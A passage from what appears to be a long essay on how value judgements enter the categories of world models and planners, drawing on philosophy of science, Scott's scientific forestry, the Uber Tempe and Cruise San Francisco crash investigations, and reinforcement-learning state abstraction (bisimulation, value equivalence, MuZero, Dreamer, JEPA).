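Ludwig attributes to Hilary Putnam the argument that nobody can separate the two parts of such a concept, so nobody can test claims that use it without making value judgements. But an engineer can often go some way towards separating them by stipulating a definition. If "hazard" means any patch where the robot falls more than once in a hundred crossings, a technician can count hazards without judging whether falling is bad, because that judgement was made when the definition was chosen. Elliott, in *Characterizing the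 Value-Free Ideal*, reports that Menon and Stegenga, two recent defenders of the ideal, argue along these lines. They hold that a concept can presuppose values without affecting what scientists infer from their evidence.

Ludwig's argument doesn't depend on words like these. "Alabama sturgeon" neither praises nor blames the fish.

### Three senses of "value-laden"

People who call a category value-laden may mean that someone chose it because of their values, that it affects things people value, or that it contains an evaluative term. A biologist who classifies the sturgeon separately from its relatives in order to save it has chosen a category because of values, but the category contains no evaluative term. An engineer might copy the evaluative label "hazard" from an old safety standard without any ethical reason for using it.

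Suppose another engineer reuses an older robot's map of free and blocked floor because this saves a week's work. The map affects things people value, because the robot breaks vases when using it. If that were enough to make a category value-laden, nearly every category in every working robot would qualify, and the term would be of little use. Elliott similarly argues that a version of the value-free ideal that forbade scientific judgements from having value-laden effects would probably be untenable, because such effects are everywhere.

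Elliott also describes Zina Ward's finer division between the reasons that motivate a judgement and the reasons that justify it. The engineer chose the floor map's categories to save a week's work and did not consider vases. But to justify the map to a resident who owns a vase, the engineer would have to argue that the time saved was worth the breakages, which is a judgement about what matters. So justifying a category can depend on values that nobody had in mind when choosing it. This sense is the most useful one for trained models, because there may be no person who chose their categories.

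### Replies in defence of value-free science

Defenders of value-freedom can reply that people may choose a question because of their values and still answer it factually. Hoyningen-Huene explains why this seems plausible. In his view, a report is objective if everything in it derives from the thing reported and the reporter has added no distortion. A historian may study a war out of patriotism, ambition or laziness and still describe it objectively. However, Hoyningen-Huene regards value-freedom only as a possible means to objectivity and accepts that inductive risk is real.

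Dressel applies the same idea to probabilities. What a climate model should predict depends on what counts as an "impact", and that depends on what people think is worth protecting. Once they have decided this, a scientist needs no further value judgement to say how likely the model is to give trustworthy estimates. Dressel concludes that an ideal scientist could work without non-epistemic values, in the sense that matters for the ideal, but he does not think such a scientist always should. If two options are equally good for science and one is better for everyone else, he thinks a scientist who chose between them by rolling a die would be blameworthy.

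Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let policymakers decide what to do. Applied to categories, this means reporting results relative to a stated scheme. For example, scientists could report that there is one tiger species under the biological species concept and two under the phylogenetic species concept.

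Brown thinks these defences fail. A reported probability is uncertain, so the scientist still has to decide when it is good enough to report. Scientists also make too many decisions in reaching a result to delegate them all. A heavily qualified report may be useless to the people who need it, so deciding how much to qualify it is also a value judgement. Brown replies to Dressel that the question is whether scientists ought to keep values out, and that Dressel has already conceded that point.

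The first of these points is the weakest, since Brown admits that each further level of uncertainty (about a probability, then about that uncertainty) may matter less in practice. Another point, which he takes from Kathleen Okruhlik and summarizes as "values in, values out", bears more directly on categories. If sexist assumptions shaped every hypothesis under consideration, even a perfectly neutral method of choosing among them would select a sexist one.

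Ludwig has a practical objection to reporting results relative to a scheme of categories. Researchers who want to measure how common domestic violence is must decide what counts as domestic violence before they collect any data. Critics of earlier research say its definitions came mostly from the experience of white middle-class families and therefore ignored what happened to many African American women. A reader who prefers a wider definition can't recalculate the results if the interviewers never asked the relevant questions.

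The objections show that stating a scheme doesn't justify it, and that a reader often can't restore what it left out. Dressel's point still holds for any fixed scheme, and none of the objections shows that a finding is false or that only people with certain values can check it.

### The forest as timber

Hoyningen-Huene describes how true statements can mislead by omission. Suppose 10,000 people attend a demonstration and 100 of them riot. A report that describes the rioters at length and hardly mentions anyone else may contain no false sentence, but it isn't objective, because its selection of facts is one-sided. He thinks whole disciplines can go wrong this way. Much nineteenth-century history dealt with politicians, diplomats and generals, and each study may have been sound while the field gave a distorted picture of the past.

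The political scientist James C. Scott describes a case with larger practical effects in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much revenue their forests could yield each year, so foresters developed ways to measure the timber. In one method, assistants carried nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered the matching nail into every trunk in a plot. They then subtracted the leftover nails of each colour from the number they had started with to get the number of trees of each size.

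This abstraction had five states per tree, and it served its purpose well. It left out most of what villagers used the forest for, such as grazing, fodder, fruit, medicinal plants and resin. It also left out the animals that lived there, which matters if a world model should represent their welfare. The foresters then began to plant forests that suited their tables, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Villagers lost many of the old uses. The first generation of trees often grew very well, but after about a century the second generation was growing noticeably worse, partly because clearing the undergrowth and planting a single species had damaged the soil.

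The foresters' categories left out both the soil and the villagers' grazing land. Soil affected tree growth, so timber forecasts eventually went wrong and gave foresters a reason to study it. The loss of grazing land need never have caused a forecasting error, so a forester who judged the tables only by their predictions could have used them indefinitely without learning of the villagers' loss.

### Which steps carry over to planners

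Ludwig's first premise applies to planners only in part. Suppose a world model records the ancestry of every fish and which other fish it can breed with. It can then produce a species count on either concept, and the objective can use whichever count its designer prefers. More generally, suppose a coarse abstraction $\phi_c$ can be computed from a finer one $\phi_f$, so that $\phi_c(s) = g(\phi_f(s))$ for some function $g$. For any objective $U$ on the coarse states,

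$$U(\phi_c(s)) = U(g(\phi_f(s)))$$

so an objective on the fine states can give exactly the same scores. With the finer model, people can settle their dispute about species in the objective, which is where the neutrality claim says values belong. They can't do so if the model stores only the number of fish in each broad group. A planner's choice of names is therefore fairly harmless, and the question is which distinctions it can afford to lose.

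Predictive accuracy can sometimes decide which category to use. Ludwig discusses medical researchers who use "Caucasian" as a proxy for the risk of hemochromatosis, a hereditary disease. The mutations are more common among people of Irish and Norwegian descent, so using the broad category wrongly flags many people, such as Italians. Data alone can show that a finer category predicts the disease better. If the finer category takes no more money or effort to use, someone who wants to predict the disease needs no further value judgement to prefer it.

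Choosing between categories requires a value judgment when they improve different predictions. Suppose the robot's memory has room for one more yes-or-no variable, and the designer can record either whether the floor is wet or whether there is a vase. Recording the wet floor would improve predictions of delivery time, and recording the vase would improve predictions of breakage. Tests can measure both improvements precisely, but to compare them the designer has to decide how many seconds of error are as bad as one unforeseen breakage. The delivery firm and the resident may well give different answers even if they agree on every measurement.

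Scoring the model on how well it predicts the whole camera image still involves deciding what matters. An ordinary pixel-by-pixel score weights a vase by how much of the picture it fills, so a larger patch of sunlight counts for more. Keeping several sets of categories side by side also involves this decision, because together they still leave something out.

Ludwig's second premise therefore holds wherever a designer has to leave out something that affects somebody. It doesn't apply to harmless omissions like the lamp in the flat upstairs. Much of the work is also still factual. Once someone has listed the harms that count, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose, engineers can test whether a model can represent them. But someone must still decide how much error to accept for each harm, and whether a small average loss is acceptable when it falls entirely on the households with vases.

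The proposal to report results relative to a stated scheme helps less with a planner than with a scientist. Someone reading a table headed "timber" can see that it omits grazing and ask the villagers about it, but a planner comparing routes has no information beyond its world model. Engineers can publish a list of what the model omits, and an operator who reads that the map ignores fragility can keep the robot out of flats with vases, but the robot itself can't use the list.

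## Categories written by hand and the 2018 Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent over a year on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the system classified the woman at each moment and what it predicted she would do next. This record shows in detail how categories that engineers wrote by hand can influence a planner's decisions.

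### From a sensor reading to the brakes

The car carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When these sensors detected an object, the system estimated its speed and heading and classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which covered anything the system couldn't identify.

An object's class determined what goal, if any, the system assigned to it. A vehicle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of following that lane, and a bicycle could get the same one. An object classed as "other" had no goal. The system treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the system might predict from their observed velocity that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

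To predict a path, the system combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions. But whenever the class changed, it stopped using the positions from before the change. In simplified notation, the predicted path at time $t$ was

$$\hat{y}_t = f(c_t,\, x_\tau, \dots, x_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the current class, the $x$ terms are positions, and $\tau$ is the time of the latest change of class. Immediately after a change, $\tau = t$ and only one position is left. An object that had been crossing the road for three seconds then got the same prediction as one that had just appeared in the same place. The sensors had distinguished the two situations, and the rule merged them.

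If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the planner normally adjusted speed or steering gently. It treated the situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. It then held off braking for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber called this delay action suppression. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

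### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph in the right-hand lane when its radar first detected the woman, about 107 metres ahead. She was walking from left to right. At that distance, steady braking at about 0.2 g would have stopped the car before it reached her.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
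| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

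The system tracked an object until impact but never predicted that it would cross the road. Each time the system reclassified the object, it discarded the evidence of sideways movement. When a classification lasted long enough for a little history to build up, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system predicted travel along the left lane, in line with its assumptions about vehicles and bicycles. At 2.5 seconds it had only a tenth of a second of history, in which a person at normal walking pace moves about 14 centimetres.

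The woman was partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and the planner generated a path around her to the right. This would have been sensible for a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, so the path led towards where she was heading.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system classified her as a bicycle again, this time in the car's own lane, and calculated that it could no longer steer around her. This was the first time it detected an emergency. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police calculated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. At the system's limit of 0.71 g, it needed about 27 metres. Because the system could not avoid the collision within its limits, it held off braking for a second, then sounded the alert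 and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A larger penalty for hitting people would have made no difference for most of this time, because none of the predicted paths crossed the car's. This was the failure in the earlier table in which the outcome has a weight but the prediction is wrong.

### The missing jaywalker

The NTSB's best-known finding is that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB explains this in two ways that don't quite agree. In its account of the recorded data, it states that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk. In its later analysis, it states that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking.

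On the first account, being a pedestrian depended partly on where a person stood, while on the second, the class was sound but its list of goals was too short. The second account fits better with the NTSB's description of path prediction, which allows for pedestrians away from crosswalks. That account implies that classifying her as a vehicle or a bicycle was a mistake in perception, and that the designers had left out a goal. If the system had consistently recognized her as a pedestrian, it might have been able to predict her path from her velocity even without that goal.

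The company knew that people jaywalked. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Trainees practised for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. Arizona law required pedestrians to use the crosswalks on that stretch, but the law was a poor predictor of where people would cross.

Anyone defending the list of goals would have had to argue that the risk to jaywalkers was acceptable, perhaps because the operator would step in. That is a judgement about what matters, even if nobody at Uber thought that jaywalkers mattered less than other people.

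### The categories and the other causes

The Board said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, not the categories. The phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. She last looked down about six seconds before impact, for about five seconds. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

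It also listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier and rarely checked the video of operators. The other two factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

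The braking design was a separate problem. Uber designed its system to delay braking because the company worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently. This is a case of inductive risk, since Uber had to decide how sure the system should be before it acted. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have begun to brake 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car would have avoided her in 17 of the variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally, so the real result could have been worse. Still, it suggests a simple backup could have made up for several seconds of bad predictions.

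Uber ran its own simulation with software from September 2018. The new version kept an object's history when its class changed and included crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. In the simulation, it recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the time of the actual impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before that time and did not hit her. Uber had also changed how the system combined sensor data, so the test can't isolate the effect of each change.

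The categories explain why the system took more than four seconds after detecting the woman to recognise an emergency, but not why nobody and nothing else stopped the car. By the time the system recognised the emergency, gentle braking was no longer enough. The Board expected a system under development to misclassify things, and faulted Uber for failing to manage that risk.

### A person under the car

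On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) published a partly redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. According to Exponent, the car's response to a collision depended partly on the type of object (vulnerable road users, or motor vehicles and other large objects) and where it hit the car (front, rear, left or right). The system worked out the location from its tracking data just before impact. By then the car's own body hid most of the woman from the relevant lidars, which could detect only her raised leg, and the system put the impact on the side. A frontal impact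 would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, in which the car pulled over to the outermost lane.

The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. In its summary, Cruise calls the map error a contributing factor and the mistaken detection of a side impact the leading cause.

Unlike the system in the Tempe crash, the Cruise system had a category that would have kept the car still, but it picked the wrong one. None of the four locations was "underneath", so the scheme also gave the system no way to describe the woman's actual position after that mistake. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera, but the system detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car eventually stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and the system treated this as a vehicle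 fault.

Earlier, the system had also failed to check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other. It tracked both accurately, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the self-driving car's path. A planner can therefore represent two objects accurately and still omit an important relation between them. Exponent doubts that reacting to the first collision would have prevented the second, although it calculated that braking when the pedestrian landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact.

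The system lost track of her as a pedestrian, but Exponent says this played no part in the dragging, because the collision response treated everything other than a motor vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, an independent reading of the published reports, objects that a car should not "forget" a person whom another vehicle has just hit a few feet away. He argues that, given the recent history, the car should have stayed still until a remote operator approved any movement.

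Exponent and Koopman can both be right. Exponent asks which inputs changed the outcome under Cruise's existing rules, and those rules did not use the fact that a pedestrian had just disappeared. Koopman thinks they should have. His criticism is more useful to a designer, because an analysis that takes the rules as fixed will miss whatever they leave out.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a defect that could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". Cruise told NHTSA that the updated software would have kept the car stationary. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating.

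### Facts that nobody listed

Uber's system assumed that an unidentified object would stay where it was. Symbolic planners, which reason with written statements about the world, make a similar assumption about everything. Later planners followed the example of STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), from 1998, also builds on STRIPS.

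A designer first declares predicates, which are the properties and relations that the planner can use. For the delivery robot these might include $\text{at}(x, y)$, meaning that $x$ is in place $y$. A state is the set of statements that are currently true. Each action has preconditions, a list of statements it makes true and a list of statements it makes false. If action $a$ is possible in state $s$, the next state is

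$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

Moving from the hall to the kitchen, for example, deletes $\text{at}(\text{robot}, \text{hall})$ and adds $\text{at}(\text{robot}, \text{kitchen})$. Everything else stays as it was.

If the designer declares no predicate for breakage, the resident cannot state the goal of keeping the vase intact. Suppose the designer adds $\text{intact}(\text{vase})$ but doesn't list breakage among the effects of moving. The formula then copies $\text{intact}(\text{vase})$ into every later state, and the planner can prove that the vase survives the short route. Since the predicted risk is zero, no penalty for breaking the vase can make the robot take the longer route, even though the ontology includes breakage.

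Classical planners also use the closed-world assumption, under which any statement missing from the state description counts as false. Suppose the robot may take a corridor only if it contains nothing fragile, and the resident puts a new vase there but nobody updates the description. The planner treats the corridor as containing nothing fragile and approves the route, instead of treating its contents as unknown and sending the robot to look.

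There are good reasons for these defaults. With 50 actions and 200 possible facts, a designer who had to state how each action affects each fact would need 10,000 statements, nearly all of them that nothing changes. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. The defaults also work well in a warehouse where the designer controls what is on the floor. Some planners can represent unknown facts or derive indirect effects from general rules, so a rule that collisions break fragile objects could cover every vase at once. But someone still has to declare "fragile" as a property, write the rule and give the planner a way to find out which objects are fragile.

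### Models of occupied space

Occupancy models follow the idea that a car doesn't need to know what something is to avoid hitting it. They divide the space around a vehicle into small cells and estimate, for each cell $i$, the probability $p(m_i = 1 \mid o_{1:t})$ that something fills it, given all the observations so far. The planner keeps out of cells that are probably full, so misclassifying an obstacle cannot make it disappear.

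An occupancy map would have helped in Tempe only if the model also predicted movement. The woman entered the car's lane only about 1.5 seconds before impact, and a map of current positions would have shown a clear lane until then. Uber's "other" class already worked much like such a map. But some occupancy models also estimate how the contents of each cell are moving. A model that kept several seconds of her steady sideways motion, regardless of her class, could have predicted that she would enter the lane, even without the concept of a pedestrian or a jaywalker.

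The Cruise collision gives some evidence from a driverless car in commercial service. The system last classified the woman correctly about 0.3 seconds before impact. About 0.25 seconds before impact, it still began to brake and steer because it had detected occupied space ahead. This was too late to prevent the collision and slowed the car by only half a mile per hour. Koopman nevertheless counts braking for a person the system could no longer identify among the things that went right.

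An occupancy model records which spaces are full, but not how bad it would be to hit what is in them. The delivery robot's map of free and blocked floor, which merged the vase with the cardboard box, is a model of this kind. On the road, an occupied cell might contain a child, an animal or a plastic bag. If there is a clear route around the object, the car can avoid it whatever it is. If the car must either brake violently in front of a lorry or drive over the object, the choice depends on what the object is.

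Prediction also depends on knowing what an object is. A child waiting at the kerb and a litter bin beside her take up similar amounts of space and are both still, but only the child may run into the road. After a collision, a car should drive clear of debris beneath it but stay where it is if a person is trapped there, and even a perfect map of the space under the car would not be enough to decide between the two.

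Cruise's designers partly covered this gap by having the collision response treat unidentified objects as vulnerable road users. This default is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which mistake is worse, and that judgement cannot come from an occupancy model. A car that treats every bag as a person will also stop for bags, and Uber was worried about unnecessary braking. Engineers can reduce such braking by attaching a class to each occupied cell, but then someone has to decide which classes to include.

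## What training makes a learned world model keep or discard

A learned world model gets its categories from training rather than from a hand-written list. Engineers choose a training objective, a network and some data, and training adjusts the network until its outputs score well on the objective. Whether the latent state distinguishes a broken vase from an intact one depends largely on whether the distinction improves the score. Some objectives score only predictions of reward and quantities derived from it, while others score predictions of the next sensor readings.

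### Abstractions defined by reward

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the abstractions then in use into five classes by what each one preserves. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises the scheme for Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the planner observes the full state. The table below starts with the finest class. In it, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of an action is the total reward the robot can expect after taking it.

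| What the abstraction preserves | Two states can merge only if |
|---|---|
| The one-step model | every action has the same reward and the same chance of leading to each abstract state |
| Values under all policies | every action has the same value, whatever policy the robot follows afterwards |
| Optimal values | every action has the same value, provided the robot acts optimally afterwards |
| The best action and its value | the same action is best and is worth the same |
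| The best action | the same action is best |

A planner that uses any of the first four abstractions can still find a policy that is optimal in the original environment. With the last one, it may settle on a suboptimal policy, even though merged states share a best action. The values of those states may differ greatly, so a planner that uses their average value can misjudge whether to enter them.

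Walsh and colleagues show the differences between abstractions in a small grid world whose state includes the agent's position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour and carries a penalty that depends on the current colour. Another advances the counter for a fixed penalty, and neither action is worth taking. An abstraction that preserves the optimal value of every action must keep the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for a bad action. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value drops the colour and keeps the position. A planner can therefore lose information about how bad an action would be because the action was never worth taking. If a designer later changes the objective so that the action looks attractive, the model can't predict its penalty.

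The finest class is closely related to bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) gives the standard definition. Sort the states into groups, and write $s \sim s'$ if two states are in the same group. The grouping is a bisimulation if, whenever $s \sim s'$, two conditions hold for every action $a$:

$$r(s,a) = r(s',a)$$

$$P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid s',a) \quad \text{for each group } C$$

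Here $P(C \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ into group $C$. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this test requires states to match in both reward and dynamics, whereas an abstraction based on values requires only that the values be equal. Researchers often treat bisimulation and the one-step model class as equivalent, although *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* argues that bisimulation can be coarser.

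In the delivery robot's flat, a model can pass even this test while discarding whether the vase is broken. Suppose each state consists of the robot's position and the vase's condition, every step has a reward of $-1$ whether or not the vase is broken, and a broken vase does not affect how the robot moves. If the model merges "at $x$, vase intact" with "at $x$, vase broken" for every position $x$, the rewards match, so the first condition holds. When the robot drives past an intact vase to position $x'$, the vase stays intact half the time and breaks half the time. Both outcomes are in the group for $x'$, so the robot enters that group with probability 1, as it would if the vase had already been broken, and the second condition holds too.

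The position-only model is therefore an exact abstraction of the flat, and the report's earlier bound on lost reward is zero. A system could learn a perfect bisimulation without representing the vase. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives a household example in which a bisimulation keeps the positions of the dishes and how dirty they are but ignores the wallpaper. Such a model would leave out the damage if the robot scraped the wall with a tray.

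### When the shards get in the way

Suppose the broken vase leaves shards that add two steps whenever the robot crosses them. The corridor state with shards and the one with an intact vase now have different consequences, so they can't merge. The two corresponding states at the front door can't merge either, because the same move from each leads to a different group. The same is true for every position from which the robot can still reach the shards.

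The model now represents the breakage, but only as a delay. If the robot has to return to the front door after the delivery, the short route out takes 4 steps. The return takes 6 steps if the robot broke the vase on the way out and 4 if it didn't, so the expected total is 9. Going out by the long route and back by the short one takes 10, so the robot still takes the short route out. Worse shards wouldn't change this choice, because the robot can always come back the long way in 6 steps. Breakage on the way out causes the resident an average loss of 10 but adds an average of only one step to the robot's trip.

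The objective still gives breakage no weight, but a designer can now change the route by adding a penalty for it, because the model represents the shards and the penalty can apply to them.

Abel (2019), in *Abstraction and RL*, remarks that he probably couldn't predict exactly where shards of glass would land or how many there would be, and asks why he would need to. For most purposes he wouldn't, but the amount of detail needed depends on who will cross the floor next, and is different for a barefoot resident than for a robot on wheels.

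Practical systems rarely use exact abstractions. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* observes that these are of little use where no two situations are exactly alike, and studies methods that merge states that are nearly alike. Merging them greatly reduces computation, but the tolerance is measured in the robot's reward. If a designer accepts differences in value of up to two steps, the model drops the vase again, because the shards never delay the robot by more than that.

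### Value equivalence and MuZero

Bisimulation defines which states a model may merge. Another approach requires the model to get the planner's calculations right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a network with limited capacity should use it for what planning needs rather than for predicting every change of state.

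Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which updates an estimate of how good each state is. Let $v$ be a function that assigns a number to every state, and let $\pi$ be a policy. The operator is

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big]$$

where $A$ is the action that the policy selects, $S'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later reward. Applying the operator again and again brings any starting estimate closer to the policy's true value function. A learned model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and so its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

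$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

Suppose a model of the flat wrongly predicts that the vase always survives, and we compare it with the real flat just before the robot drives past the vase. If $v$ depends only on the robot's position, the true operator and the model's operator return the same number, so the model passes. If we also test a function that equals 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken, the true operator returns $r + 0.5\gamma$ and the model's operator returns $r + \gamma$, so the model fails. This one extra function is enough to expose the error, but someone has to consider the vase important enough to add the function.

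Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the set of policies $\Pi$ and the set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ grow, until only a perfect model remains. Before that point, much of the model can be undetermined. A world with 20 states and 4 actions has 1,520 free transition probabilities. By their formula, matching five independent functions under four independent policies may still leave up to 1,200 of them undetermined.

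A model can be useful despite this freedom. Grimm and colleagues also show that ordinary maximum-likelihood training on transitions may miss a value-equivalent model, even when the network could have represented one. A designer who cares only about delivery times may get better deliveries from a model that ignores the vase.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, weaken the condition further. The model only has to give each policy its true value, and any policy that is optimal in such a model is optimal in the environment. If part of the state never affects value, such as the background of an image, they note that the model is "free to assign arbitrary dynamics" to it. When the reward depends only on delivery time, the vase doesn't affect value either, so a model in which broken vases mend themselves overnight would satisfy the condition as well as an accurate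 one.

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019. It learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a high level without access to their rules. An encoder turns the current observation into a latent state. Given a latent state and a candidate action, a second network predicts the next latent state and the reward. A third network estimates the value of each latent state and assigns a probability to each possible next action. A tree search uses these outputs to compare sequences of actions.

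During training, the system replays a recorded sequence of actions through its own latent states and compares three kinds of output with targets. In simplified form the loss is

$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \big[\ell_r(r_{t+k}, \hat{r}_k) + \ell_v(G_{t+k}, \hat{v}_k) + \ell_p(\pi_{t+k}, \hat{p}_k)\big]$$

The first term of the loss compares predicted reward with the reward the system received. The second compares predicted value with an estimate $G$ based on the rewards that followed, and the third compares the predicted action probabilities with those that the tree search produced. No term compares a latent state with an image. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, minimising this loss minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

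Keeping only what helps predict the result is an advantage in chess, where nothing else matters. But a flat contains many things, such as a vase, that matter to someone and don't affect a delivery. Wang and colleagues write that rewards, tasks and search targets largely determine what models like MuZero preserve. The training loss doesn't actively remove other information, though, so a network might retain traces of the vase by accident or because the same features help it recognise doorways. Only a test of the trained model can show whether information about the vase is missing.

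### Reconstructing the image

Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, also uses an encoder, a latent state and a network that predicts the next latent state from an action. During training, a decoder learns to rebuild the camera image from the latent state, and another network learns to predict the reward. Training the decoder favors latent states that retain information about the vase, even when reward doesn't depend on it. The system learns a policy from imagined sequences of latent states, without generating images for them.

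The usual measure of the decoder's error is the squared difference between the real and rebuilt image, added up over all the pixels:

$$L_{\text{image}} = \sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2$$

As an earlier section noted, such a score weights objects by their size. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a vase in the corner might cover 12 pixels. If the vase differs from the floor behind it by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, leaving it out adds $12 \times 0.5^2 = 3$ to the squared error. Getting the brightness of a 400-pixel patch of sunlight wrong by only 0.1 adds $400 \times 0.1^2 = 4$. A network that can't do both would therefore reduce its error more by correcting the sunlight than by representing the vase. A crack in the vase may change only a pixel or two, so missing it would add even less to the error.

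If the network has enough capacity that it doesn't have to discard some details to keep others, reconstruction has an advantage over a loss based on reward alone, because every visible object contributes to the reconstruction loss. People can also check the decoded images for the vase. Wang and colleagues count this as a strength of models that generate observations, but warn that a realistic image may still misrepresent causes and physics.

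In 2024 Eloi Alonso, Adam Jelley and colleagues made small visual details central to their case for DIAMOND, a world model that generates images of Atari games by diffusion. They compared it with an earlier model, IRIS, which compressed each image into a limited set of discrete codes. In IRIS's images, enemies sometimes appeared as rewards and rewards as enemies. These errors affected only a few pixels, but an agent that learns inside such a model can learn to chase the wrong thing. DIAMOND also scored its predictions pixel by pixel, so its improvement came from avoiding that compression, not from giving more weight to the pixels that mattered. The two systems differed in other ways, however, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of compression alone.

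### Predicting the next latent state

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun has promoted, omits the decoder. The encoder maps the current observation to a latent state $z_t$ and the next observation to $z_{t+1}$. A predictor estimates $z_{t+1}$ from $z_t$ and the action. The training loss is the distance between the predicted and actual latent states, so the network does not have to reproduce details such as flickering sunlight.

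The encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every observation the same latent state. Engineers call this collapse and add a second term to the training loss to prevent it. One such term, SIGReg, spreads the latent states evenly in all directions by pushing them toward a standard Gaussian distribution, but it doesn't specify what that spread should represent.

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with unstable modes. These are directions, such as the tilt of an upright pole, in which a small disturbance keeps growing unless a controller corrects it. The paper first proves, for linear systems, that a controller using only the latent state can stabilise the system if and only if the encoder preserves every mode that doesn't die out by itself. It then proves that training can reach the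 lowest possible loss while the encoder discards every unstable mode.

One of their examples has two coordinates. In its simplest form,

$$x_{1,t+1} = 0.85\,x_{1,t} + 0.6\,a_t, \qquad x_{2,t+1} = 1.25\,x_{2,t} + a_t$$

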